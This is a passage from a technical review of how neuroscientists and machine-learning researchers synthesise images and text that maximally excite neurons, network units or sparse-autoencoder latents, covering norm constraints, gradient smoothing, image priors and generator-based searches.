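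Clipping limits this concentration. Sobotka and colleagues trained on photographs with pixel values scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so clipping values to between −1 and 1 keeps each pixel within one standard deviation of the mean. Many of the brightest and darkest pixels in the 12-by-12 patch would reach that limit, while an image spread evenly over the whole frame, with a standard deviation of 0.15, would almost never reach it. They clip after rescaling, so an image with clipped pixels ends the round with a norm slightly below 7.2.

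Clipping pixel values too tightly can make the images worse, as Erhan and colleagues found when they kept every pixel between 0 and 1, the range of the handwritten digits on which they had trained their networks. They point out that the aim is something like a filter, which need not lie in the same range as the input images. A filter has negative weights, which an image with no negative values cannot match. Experimenters who want to show the image to an animal have less freedom, because a monitor cannot go darker than black or brighter than white.

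### Rescaling in every round or only at the end

For a linear unit, the timing of the rescaling makes little difference. An unconstrained search finds the right pattern at too high a contrast, and rescaling once at the end corrects the contrast. The same is true of any LN model with a rising curve.

For a nonlinear model, the best pattern can depend on the contrast. Suppose that an image contains an amount x₁ of one pattern and an amount x₂ of another, and that the model's response is

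f(x) = x₁ + x₂²

The first pattern matters more at low contrast, because the square of a small number is tiny, and the second matters more at high contrast. Among images with a norm of 1, the best is (0.50, 0.87), with a response of 1.25. Among images with a norm of 10, the best is (0.50, 9.99), which is almost purely the second pattern. Scaling that image down to a norm of 1 gives (0.05, 1.00) and a response of 1.05, which is 16% below the best available. A researcher looking at the rescaled image would also conclude that the neuron does not respond to the first pattern, although that pattern contributes 0.5 of the 1.25 response to the best image with a norm of 1.

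Rescaling at the end is safe when raising the contrast multiplies the responses to all images by the same factor. The energy model of a complex cell has this property because doubling the contrast quadruples every response. Deep networks generally lack it because their layers contain constants that do not scale with the image and their activation functions are nonlinear, so a higher-contrast image can activate a different set of internal features.

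The method of Walker and Sinz is vulnerable to this problem. Their search had no fixed norm, and although blurring the image in every round limited the growth in contrast, they set the final contrast only after the search. The image that the model ranked first during the search was therefore not necessarily first at the contrast the mice saw. Different random starts gave similar MEIs, so the search was reproducible, but this does not show that adjusting the contrast last was harmless, because every run did so. Resetting the contrast in every round, as Ding and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues do, removes the doubt with almost no extra computation, because the model then evaluates each candidate image at the final contrast.

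### Why raw gradients produce noise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that following the gradient alone fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. With enough steps, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the fine patterns dominate.

Part of the cause is the network's architecture. Many networks contain strided convolutions, in which a filter moves two or more pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the filter's positions, so the pixels covered twice tend to get larger slopes, and a checkerboard appears in the gradient whatever the unit detects. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of pixels, have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues think this is an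 important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully understand the cause.

The starting image adds more noise. Any image is a sum of striped patterns with different spacings and orientations, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. Closely spaced stripes have a high spatial frequency. White noise contains all the patterns in equal measure, and about three quarters of them repeat more often than once every four pixels in at least one direction. The random starting image therefore consists mostly of fine patterns, whereas photographs have most of their contrast in coarse ones. Walker and Sinz note that this noise obscures the useful part of the gradient, most of all early in the search, because the noise depends heavily on the starting image. The model's slopes for very fine patterns are also unreliable, and smoothing suppresses the errors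 that remain after averaging several networks.

### Smoothing the gradient and smoothing the image

Walker and Sinz passed the gradient through a filter that multiplies each striped pattern by a factor proportional to

(ωₓ² + ω_y²)^(−α)

where ωₓ and ω_y are the pattern's horizontal and vertical frequencies. They set α to 0.1 after looking at the resulting images. This is a mild setting. In an image 64 pixels wide, vertical stripes can repeat between once and 32 times across the frame. The factor for the finest stripes is 32^(−0.2) = 0.5 times the factor for the coarsest, so the filter only halves their share of the gradient.

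Ding and colleagues blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. With a standard deviation of one pixel, the filter weakens fine detail much more than coarse detail. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93% of their strength, while those that repeat every 8 pixels keep 73%, every 4 pixels about 29%, and every 2 pixels about 1%.

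Blurring the image, unlike blurring the gradient, affects everything the search has built up so far, not just the latest step. Suppose that a pattern has a constant slope, so that each step adds the same amount of it, and that blurring keeps a fraction k of the pattern. If the blur acts on the gradient, the pattern grows by k times the step in every round. Even the finest stripes, with k near 0.01, reach the equivalent of ten full steps after 1,000 rounds. If the blur acts on the image, the pattern stops growing when blurring removes as much as each step adds, at k/(1 − k) steps' worth. For the finest stripes, that is about a hundredth of a step, however long the search runs.

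However, the same one-pixel filter would also stop stripes that repeat every 8 pixels before they had gained three steps' worth of growth. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring the image in effect penalises high frequencies, and that it discourages real edges as well as noise. Walker and Sinz dealt with this by narrowing the filter during the search. Heavy blurring early on removes the noise in the random starting image while the search settles on a coarse pattern, and lighter blurring later lets corners and fine strokes develop.

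Filtering the gradient is called preconditioning. Olah and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to ordinary gradient ascent on the same objective in a stretched version of image space, where the search moves more slowly along fine patterns. It is not simply a weaker penalty, because the peaks of the objective stay where they are. Filtering changes how fast the search moves in each direction and, if there are several peaks, which one it climbs. Olah and colleagues could not tell for certain whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint, because their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

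When the gradient is smoothed, renormalising the image after each step changes where the search ends. Suppose the two numbers in the linear unit's filter (3, 4) now stand for a coarse and a fine pattern instead of two pixels, and smoothing halves the fine part of the gradient. Each step then adds a multiple of (3, 2), and after many rounds of rescaling the image approaches (3, 2) scaled to a norm of 1, which is (0.83, 0.55). The response is 4.71, compared with a maximum of 5. The search settles on a smoothed copy of the filter because smoothing reduces only the fine part of each step, while rescaling multiplies both parts of the image by the same factor. An MEI computed with a filtered gradient and a fixed norm is therefore not exactly the image that maximises the prediction. It is smoother, but its predicted response is lower, by 6% in this case.

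If the model's fine detail reflects errors in its slopes, smoothing brings the image closer to what the real neuron prefers. If the neuron responds to fine detail, smoothing hides that. Walker and Sinz applied the same procedure to their LN model, and the resulting images lacked the fine detail of the MEIs and often looked slightly smaller. Smoothing cannot explain that difference, because both sets of images were smoothed. The nonlinear model's gradient must have favoured fine detail more strongly, but that alone does not establish that the neurons respond to it.

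Some methods restrict the image itself. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searches for V4 neurons that fix the strength of every striped pattern in the image at its average over 10,000 photographs. Only the phases, the positions of the stripes, can change, which prevents noise from building up. Each round of the search also uses four randomly shifted copies of the image, which favours images that still excite the neuron when they move slightly. Fixing the strengths gives every MEI the frequency content of an average photograph, whatever the neuron prefers. This constraint is a simple image prior, and learned models of natural images are much stronger priors.

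### Many neurons at once

A recording can contain thousands of neurons, and running one search after another would waste most of a graphics processor's capacity. Batching runs many searches in parallel. The computer holds a stack of n images, one for each neuron, and maximises the sum of the n predictions:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the whole image for neuron 1. Changing x₁ affects only the first term of F, so the gradient of F with respect to x₁ equals the gradient of f₁(x₁). One backward pass therefore produces all n gradients, each identical to the one a separate search would compute. A standard encoding model predicts every neuron's response to every image, which for 100 neurons and 100 images gives a table of 10,000 numbers. The sum uses only the 100 diagonal entries, which are the predicted responses of each neuron to its own image.

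The searches are independent only if nothing else connects the images, and two common operations can connect them. One is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature and appears throughout the core of Walker and Sinz's network. During fitting, the layer subtracts the feature's average over all the images in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. If two images have feature values a₁ and a₂, subtracting the average leaves (a₁ − a₂)/2 for the first image, so the search could raise the first neuron's prediction by changing the second neuron's image. To prevent this, researchers freeze the layer so that it uses fixed averages stored during fitting.

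The other operation is renormalisation. The program has to compute the norm of each image separately and rescale each one to the full limit. With a single norm for the whole stack, raising the contrast of one image would leave less for the others. If two linear neurons had filters with norms of 5 and 1, their summed response would be highest when the first image had five times the contrast of the second. It also matters that the objective is a sum and not an average. Averaging over 100 neurons would make every gradient 100 times smaller, so the same step size would move the images 100 times more slowly.

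Sobotka and colleagues reported how long the procedure took on datasets of more than 7,000 neurons each. On one Nvidia Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017, fitting the encoding model took about 15 minutes and computing the MEIs took about 55 minutes, or less than half a second per neuron. Both steps are needed only once per dataset, and together they took a small fraction of the 11 hours needed to train the decoder.

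### The MEI mask

An MEI covers the whole frame, but most of its area is usually close to uniform grey. Researchers often need to know which part drives the neuron's response, for instance to cut a matching window out of a photograph and compare its effect with the MEI's. The MEI mask marks this region with values between 0 and 1. Applying the mask leaves the image unchanged inside the region, turns it mean grey outside, and blends the two at the edge.

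Walker and Sinz used the fitted model to decide how large the mask should be. They first calculated how far each pixel's value was from the image's mean and kept the pixels where this distance exceeded its standard deviation across the image. They then drew the convex hull around these pixels, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them, and softened its edge with a two-pixel blur. They greyed out everything outside the mask and ran the masked image through the model. They then shaved a one-pixel layer off the hull, blurred the edge again and repeated the test until the predicted response first fell below 90% of its value with the original mask. The final mask therefore retains about 90% of that response.

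Ding and colleagues located the region using only the image. They selected pixels more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, closed small gaps, kept the largest connected region, drew the convex hull around it and blurred the edge by 1.5 pixels. They used the model only when they needed a tight fit to compare MEIs with crops from photographs, shrinking the mask until the predicted response fell below 95% of that to the full MEI.

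The thresholds are conventions, and a different choice gives a larger or smaller mask. Taking the convex hull fills in any hollow, so a ring-shaped MEI gets a disc for a mask, and keeping only the largest connected region drops any separate second patch. The mask also doesn't contain everything that affects the neuron. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that MEIs match classical measurements of the receptive field well, while the surrounding area that can strengthen or weaken the response extends far beyond them. Texture in that area may change how strongly the neuron responds to its MEI, even though the MEI is blank there.

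## How is this related to feature visualisation in neural networks?

Researchers who study artificial networks had been optimising images by gradient ascent for ten years when Walker and Sinz applied the method to models of mouse neurons.

### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues named the method activation maximisation in 2009. They wanted to know what the units in a network's upper layers compute. Researchers can display a first-layer unit's weights as a picture because it has one weight per pixel, but a higher unit's weights are on other units and do not form a picture. Researchers can look up the dataset images that activate a higher unit most, but they must then decide how many to keep and work out what those images have in common. Erhan's group instead searched for the image of a fixed norm that maximises h(x), the unit's activation before its nonlinear function.

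They trained three-layer networks without labels, some on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. For each unit they studied, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most of the searches led to roughly the same pattern with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, because a third-layer unit is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels and the searches could easily have ended on different peaks. Some third-layer units of the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, and units of the photograph networks produced gratings and corners. When the researchers also tested each image on other units, it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

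With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one pattern. Erhan's group suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and doubted that a unit could be described so simply for larger images. Even where nine searches agree, another pattern that none of them found may excite the unit more strongly.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a much larger network, a CNN that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Each output unit of this network stands for a known class, so they knew which unit to maximise. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximised

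S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S(x) is the score for the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two versions treat contrast differently. For a linear score w · x, the best image under the penalty is w/(2λ). With λ = 2.5, a filter of (3, 4) gives the image (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of 1, and a filter of (6, 8) gives (1.2, 1.6), which has a norm of 2. A fixed penalty therefore gives units with larger weights higher-contrast images. This is harmless if people only look at the images, but a neuroscientist who compares responses to them needs equal contrast.

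Simonyan and colleagues also chose to maximise a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Suppose the only classes are banana and lemon, and both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If the search changes the image so that the lemon score falls to −3, the probability of banana rises to 99.3%, although the image contains no more evidence of a banana than before. The images they made by maximising the probability were less clear.

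Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, suggest another reason why maximising probabilities worked badly. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. If the starting image has a probability of 0.001 for the class, every slope is a thousand times smaller than the logarithm's, so the search barely changes the image. Maximising the logarithm avoids this and works well in practice. It also favours images that activate the chosen class more than other classes. Maximising the score for "hartebeest" instead is likely to produce an image that also activates "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike.

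The method reached a wide audience in June 2015, when Google published the blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), with images that became known as DeepDream. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as a banana. This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. When they did the same for dumbbells, the images also contained muscular arms. They suggest the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

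Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from photographs and increased the activity of a whole layer, which turned a cloud slightly resembling a bird into a detailed bird. Olah and colleagues write this objective as the sum of the layer's squared activations, which explains why the features a photograph already activates grow fastest. The slope of a² is 2a times the slope of a, so a unit with an activation of 3 has three times as much influence on the change to the image as an equally sensitive unit with an activation of 1.

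### Choosing what to maximise

By 2017 researchers had a range of targets. Olah and colleagues, whose article made "feature visualisation" a common name for the method, describe these:

| Target | What the search increases |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation of one channel at one position in the image |
| Channel | Activation of one channel at all positions |
| Layer | Sum of the squared activations of all units in a layer |
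| Class score | Output for one class before the softmax |
| Class probability | Output for one class after the softmax |
| Direction | Weighted sum of the activations of several channels |

"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) uses the channel objective for most of its images. Every position in the frame contributes to this objective, so the search tends to fill the frame with copies of a pattern. An image optimised for a single neuron, like an MEI, has content only within that neuron's receptive field.

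The last row treats the activations of a layer's n channels as a point in n-dimensional space. A single channel is one axis of this space, and any weighted mixture of channels is another direction. When Olah and colleagues added a channel for mosaics to one for black-and-white images, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They found that random directions also often produce interpretable images, though less often than single channels.

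An MEI also belongs in the last row. In the encoding model of Walker and Sinz, a neuron's predicted response rises with a weighted sum of the core features at the neuron's location, so the neuron's weights define a direction in feature space. The MEI is a feature visualisation of that direction at one position. The recorded neuron fixes the direction for an experimenter, whereas a researcher studying an artificial network has to choose which directions to visualise.

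### Into neuroscience

Walker and Sinz write that work on visualising the hidden features of artificial networks inspired their procedure, citing Erhan, Simonyan and Olah among others. They took the filter on the gradient from Olah's article, and the blur that narrows during the search from a 2015 blog post by Audun Øygard on visualising the classes of an image classifier. They named their cycle of recording, modelling, synthesising images and showing them to the same neurons an "inception loop" after Christopher Nolan's film, whereas the Google researchers named Inceptionism after the architecture of their network.

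Neuroscience also influenced feature visualisation. Nguyen and colleagues describe the search for preferred stimuli as a neuroscience method and begin their survey with Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. Erhan and colleagues ended their report with a plan to compare high-level units with what neuroscientists believe the higher visual areas encode. Neuroscientists had also proposed optimising stimuli with a neural network before deep learning, and Walker and Sinz cite a 1992 paper on monkey V1 as one such proposal. Two teams had already used versions of the method with a learned image generator on neurons in living macaques.

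### The same search on a different object

Walker and Sinz maximised an objective of the same form as Erhan's, with the predicted response f(x) in place of the activation h(x). Erhan's h(x) is the activation of the unit being studied, whereas f(x) is a model's prediction of how a neuron will respond.

| | Unit of an artificial network | Neuron in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Function that the search maximises | The unit itself | A model fitted to recordings of the neuron |
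| Slopes | Exact | Exact for the model, estimates for the neuron |
| Test of the finished image | One run of the network | A new recording from the same neuron |
| Response to a repeated image | Identical each time | Different each time |
| Usual target | Channel, class score or direction | One neuron |

A test on a network takes a fraction of a second. Nguyen's survey describes a network that writes captions for photographs. When researchers synthesised images that made the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", the images showed branches and trees but no birds. They suspected the network had learned to associate branches with birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph and ran the network again, the caption still mentioned a bird.

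To run a comparable test on a mouse, Walker and Sinz had to find the same cells under the microscope on another day. They then showed 150 MEIs and 150 images from the LN model 20 times each, and 100 photographs 10 times each. These 7,000 presentations took about an hour and three quarters.

They needed the repeats because neurons are noisy. Suppose a neuron fires five spikes on average for its MEI and four for a rival image, with Poisson-distributed counts, so the variances are also five and four. The difference between two single responses then has a variance of nine and a standard deviation of three spikes, three times the average difference between the images. Averaging 20 showings of each image reduces the standard deviation to 0.67 spikes, and 36 showings of each reduce it to half a spike. For an artificial unit, a single comparison reveals a difference of any size.

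### What can go wrong

The activation a synthesised image produces is a fact about the unit, so if the image is meaningless static, the unit does respond strongly to static. People can still draw wrong conclusions from the image, for instance that no other image would activate the unit more, that the unit responds in the same way to ordinary photographs, or that it responds to nothing else. The dumbbell images correctly showed that arms raised the network's score for dumbbells, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the class label that the unit detects only dumbbells.

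Researchers make the images to draw these inferences. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes Erhan's modest hope that visualisations can help people understand the functions a network has learned, as well as later claims that they reveal what the network detects.

People can draw all the same wrong inferences from an MEI as from a feature visualisation, and an MEI can also be wrong because the model's gradients are wrong. Showing the image to the neuron can reveal this error, but looking at the image more carefully cannot.

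This weakens one of the main arguments for synthesising images. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, the photographs that activate a "bird" unit may all show birds on branches, but an image optimised from noise will include a branch only if the branch itself raises the activation. The argument holds for an artificial unit, because the optimisation uses the unit's own gradients. An encoding model, though, may learn to respond to branches when only birds drive the neuron, because the two occur together in its training photographs. The MEI would then contain a branch that the neuron ignores.

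In feature visualisation, constraints on the image, such as smoothing, keep the search away from patterns that activate the artificial unit but never occur in real images. When the search is for a neuron's preferred stimulus, they also keep it close to the images on which the model's predictions of the neuron's response are reliable.

### New targets: vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Most classic feature visualisations come from CNNs, whose filters define the channels. A vision transformer has no such filters in its main layers. It cuts the image into small patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and updates every list using information from all the others. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treated each position in the lists as a channel and maximised its value over all patches. They applied the same procedure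 to three CNNs and one transformer, ViT-B/16, using 1,000 steps per image with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

For classes such as ladybird and pineapple, all four networks produced images with recognisable features, such as red and black spots. The transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the way it combines information from the whole image in every layer. They also report that larger models tend to produce more abstract images and that the search becomes harder as models grow. But the transformer had 86 million parameters and the CNNs had between 4 and 26 million, so the differences between their images could come from size, architecture or both. The researchers also judged the images by eye.

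Researchers have also changed what they count as a unit. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a single unit can be a poor target. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger network. It computes

f = σ(Wa + b)

where a is the list of the layer's activations, W and b are fitted weights and constants, and σ sets weak responses to zero. It then tries to reconstruct a from f. The list f is much longer than a, and a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at zero for any given input. Each entry, called a latent, ideally corresponds to a single concept. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for synthesising text that activates chosen latents, is built on the view that latents offer a more precise target than neurons.

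A latent is a direction in the layer's activation space with a threshold, so researchers can search for its preferred input in the same way. As with an artificial unit, they can compute its activation exactly for any input, so they know how strongly a synthesised input activates it. But like an MEI's model neuron, the latent is the product of a fit, and the synthesised input does not show that the larger network uses that direction for anything.

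### Why text blocks gradient ascent

Most work on latents concerns language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). Gradient ascent on an image works because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but the token "cat" can't be changed slightly to make it more like "dog".

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a search can adjust those numbers smoothly. But the result usually matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest one can destroy the activation. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that earlier attempts of this kind failed on BERT, a language model from 2018. Searches that blend tokens during the optimisation also failed on BERT, though they had moderate success on smaller models.

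The gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. If the current token has embedding E₁ and a candidate has embedding E₂, the estimated effect of the swap is (E₂ − E₁) · ∇f, the change in the embedding multiplied by the slopes. This estimate is reliable for small changes, but swapping a token is a large one. Suppose an embedding is a single number z, the activation is 2z − z², and the current token is at z = 0, where the slope is 2. For a candidate at z = 1, the estimated gain is 2 and the true gain is 1. For a candidate at z = 3, the estimated gain is 6, but the activation falls by 3. The candidate with the higher estimate is the worse choice, so a search has to run its candidates through the model to find their true activations.

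Thompson and colleagues combined the two steps in an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It maintains eight prompts, each 12 tokens long, and repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Compute the gradient for each prompt and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
2. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for a shortlisted one.
3. Run all 256 variants through the model and measure each one's activation and fluency.
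4. Keep eight prompts, each the best under a different balance between activation and fluency.

A prompt is fluent if a language model assigns high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, measures fluency, and a lower value means more ordinary text. Without the fluency term, the search produces gibberish. The search uses eight balances between activation and fluency at once, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one in advance. The resulting prompts range from readable ones with moderate activation to strange ones with high activation. The algorithm tests 76,800 prompts in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

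Thompson's team applied EPO to neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to misspellings such as "exmaple" and, more strongly, to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find. Activations above 5 almost always came from such phrases, while many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. At a typical level of fluency, the synthesised prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

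The search was far less consistent than Erhan's. Over 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation for this one neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For random directions in the model's activation space, EPO reached the highest values when the researchers ignored fluency, but the best passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better when prompts had to be about as fluent as that text. Scanning text serves thousands of units at once, whereas EPO needs a new run for each, so EPO takes less compute only when researchers study a few units.

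*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addresses the problem of poor starting points. A latent may respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and a search that starts far from that token may never find it. The method first builds several separate groups of prompts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the prompts with the highest activations. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, choosing half of the swaps with the gradient and half from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. The groups do not compete directly, so variants of one early success cannot displace the rest.

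The researchers tested the method on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. It found a prompt with higher activation than EPO did for 78.6% of the latents, and beat a simpler token-swapping method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for 70.4%. EPO also optimises for fluent prompts, but the researchers scored only activation, so the comparison with EPO is not quite even.

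Cardoso and colleagues also examined why the searches get stuck. When they ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset. Shortlisted tokens with higher estimated gains were barely more likely to improve the prompt, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top of the list. Larger penalties on unlikely text made GCG's results worse, and at a moderate penalty three raters found the prompts no easier to interpret.

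## How natural should the synthesised image be?

The images that activate a unit most strongly often look like noise to people, and an encoding model's predictions are least reliable for patterns unlike its training photographs. Researchers therefore steer the search towards images that resemble photographs, using an assumption or learned model called an image prior. Smoothing is a weak prior, and researchers have built much stronger ones.

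### From no constraint to real photographs

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues arrange the options by how tightly they constrain the image:

| Constraint | What the search can produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any image | Fine patterns that activate the unit but do not occur in real images |
| Penalty on fine detail | Smooth images | Weakens real edges as well as noise |
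| Robustness to small changes | Images that still activate the unit when they move, turn or change size slightly | Not enough on its own for large modern networks |
| Learned prior | Images that a model of photographs can produce or rates as likely | Unclear what came from the unit |
| Search among photographs | Only existing photographs | Objects that merely accompany what drives the unit |

The program makes an image robust by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling it before each step. Random shifts (jitter) suppress fine patterns because these depend on exact position. Suppose a linear unit responds to stripes that repeat every two pixels. Moving the image by one pixel puts light stripes where the dark ones were, so the gradients from the two positions cancel. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels instead, the average of the two gradients keeps 98% of their strength.

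Neuroscientists use much the same range of methods. *NEvo* (2026) lists studies that screen large image collections with an encoding model, follow the model's gradients under statistical constraints, or add a learned image generator.

A stronger prior gives a more readable picture but makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture reflect the unit's preference. Suppose images have two pixels and the prior is a generator that can only produce images in which both pixels are equal. A unit with weights (1, 0) responds only to the first pixel. Among images with a norm of 1, its best image is (1, 0), with a response of 1. The best image the generator can produce for this unit is (0.71, 0.71), with a response of 0.71, and the second pixel is bright only because the generator makes the pixels equal. A unit that responds only to the second pixel would give the same picture. A unit with weights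 (1, −1) does not respond to any image the generator can produce, although its response to (0.71, −0.71) is 1.41.

The same constraint can also compensate for an error in the fitted model. In the earlier example of a neuron with true weights (1, 1) and a fitted model with weights (3, −1), the unconstrained search produced an image that only weakly excited the neuron. If the search allows only equal pixels, the same model leads to (0.71, 0.71), the neuron's true MEI. A prior can therefore make an MEI more accurate if it keeps the search among images for which the encoding model is reliable.

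### Searching inside an image generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) optimised a code instead of pixels. The code is a list of numbers that a deep generator network turns into a colour image. The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a CNN that classifies objects. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. In training, the generator had to match each photograph's pixels and its features in a network, and produce images that a second network could not distinguish from photographs. A generator trained against a second network is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

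The search keeps the weights of both the generator and the network under study fixed, and repeats these steps:

1. Feed the code to the generator to get an image.
2. Run the image through the network under study and note the unit's activation.
3. Compute the slope of the activation with respect to each number in the code, by backpropagating through both networks.
4. Change the code in the direction that raises the activation, with a small penalty on the code's norm.
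5. Cut back any number in the code that lies outside the range typical of real photographs.

In symbols, the search looks for the code

y* = argmax [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where G(y) is the generated image, h is the unit's activation and λ is 0.005. Step 5 matters because the generator has only learned to handle codes that come from photographs. Without it, the images were substantially worse.

The choice of code also affects the synthesised image. Codes taken from CaffeNet's convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer, in which each number reflects the whole image, gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search adjusts each area without information about the overall layout. They chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how recognisable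 an image was and how strongly it activated a unit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the realistic look came from the units or from the generator by training three networks, each on 1,000 classes of normal photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, units for the normal classes mostly gave coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours, while units for the altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

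They also looked at classes whose images lacked a whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the bus in a standard view. When they moved those photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the image for that class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore draw a whole bus, and the earlier image lacked one because few of the training photographs showed it.

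These tests are good evidence that the generator does not impose its own style on everything. But the researchers judged the results by eye, and the alterations affected whole pictures, so a generator that reproduces wrong colours could still add a background that the unit ignores. The method worked well for a network with nearly the same architecture trained on scenes, but produced worse images for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which have different designs. It also drew the faces of people and animals poorly.

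### Live neurons in place of a gradient

A real neuron has no gradient to compute. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, kept a generator of the same kind, with codes of 4,096 numbers, and searched for the best code with a genetic algorithm. Their method, XDream, needs no encoding model, because the neuron's own firing scores each image. They used it on monkeys that had learned to hold their gaze on a spot:

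1. Start with 40 codes that produce random grey textures.
2. Show each image once for a tenth of a second, and count the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appears.
3. Keep the 10 codes with the strongest responses unchanged.
4. Make 30 new codes by mixing pairs of existing ones. Stronger codes are more likely to become parents, and one parent contributes 75% of the numbers and the other 25%.
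5. Change each number in the new codes at random with a probability of one in four.
6. Repeat for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

A full run uses 10,000 synthetic images for a single recording site, whereas Walker and Sinz modelled more than 2,000 neurons from half as many photographs. Each generation also included ordinary reference pictures, so the researchers could tell the effect of better images apart from a general change in the neuron's activity.

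In 45 of 46 searches in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys, responses to the synthetic images changed significantly. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes a second, depending on the animal. Responses to the reference pictures stayed about the same or fell slightly. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference picture in 25 of the 46 searches, and was higher in 24 of those.

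For one neuron, three searches on different days all ended in a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. When the researchers later tested the neuron with 2,550 pictures, five of the ten that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. Another site responded best to photographs of a staff member in a protective mask and gown. It fired four more spikes a second to these than to its synthetic images, which somewhat resembled that person.

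The images that Ponce and colleagues synthesised beat a comparison set of at most a few thousand pictures, so some unseen photograph might excite these neurons more. In later tests on artificial units, Xiao and Kreiman found that the best of a random sample of photographs usually excited a unit much less than the best of a million did. But Ponce and colleagues also report that their images did better than images optimised on CNN models of the neurons, which suggests that a fitted model's errors can hurt the result more than the noise in a direct search does.

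The images were mixtures of shapes, colours and textures that did not look like photographs. Some contained a patch of a fixed shape to the right of the centre. Ponce's team identified the patch as a fault of the generator, because it appeared in the same place in many contexts, including simulated searches without any neuron. The patch clearly came from the prior, but it was easy to spot only because it was always the same. A generator's tendency to draw certain backgrounds or colours would be harder to notice.

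Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream on artificial networks and found that a generator trained on scenes produced images that activated units about as strongly as those from a generator trained mainly on objects. This held for networks trained on either kind of photograph, so strong activation does not require the generator and the unit to have learned from the same pictures. The result is weak evidence about how the images look, since very different pictures can activate a unit equally.

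### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from photographs. During training, researchers mix a clean photograph x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

and the network learns to estimate ε from the mixture xₜ. The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

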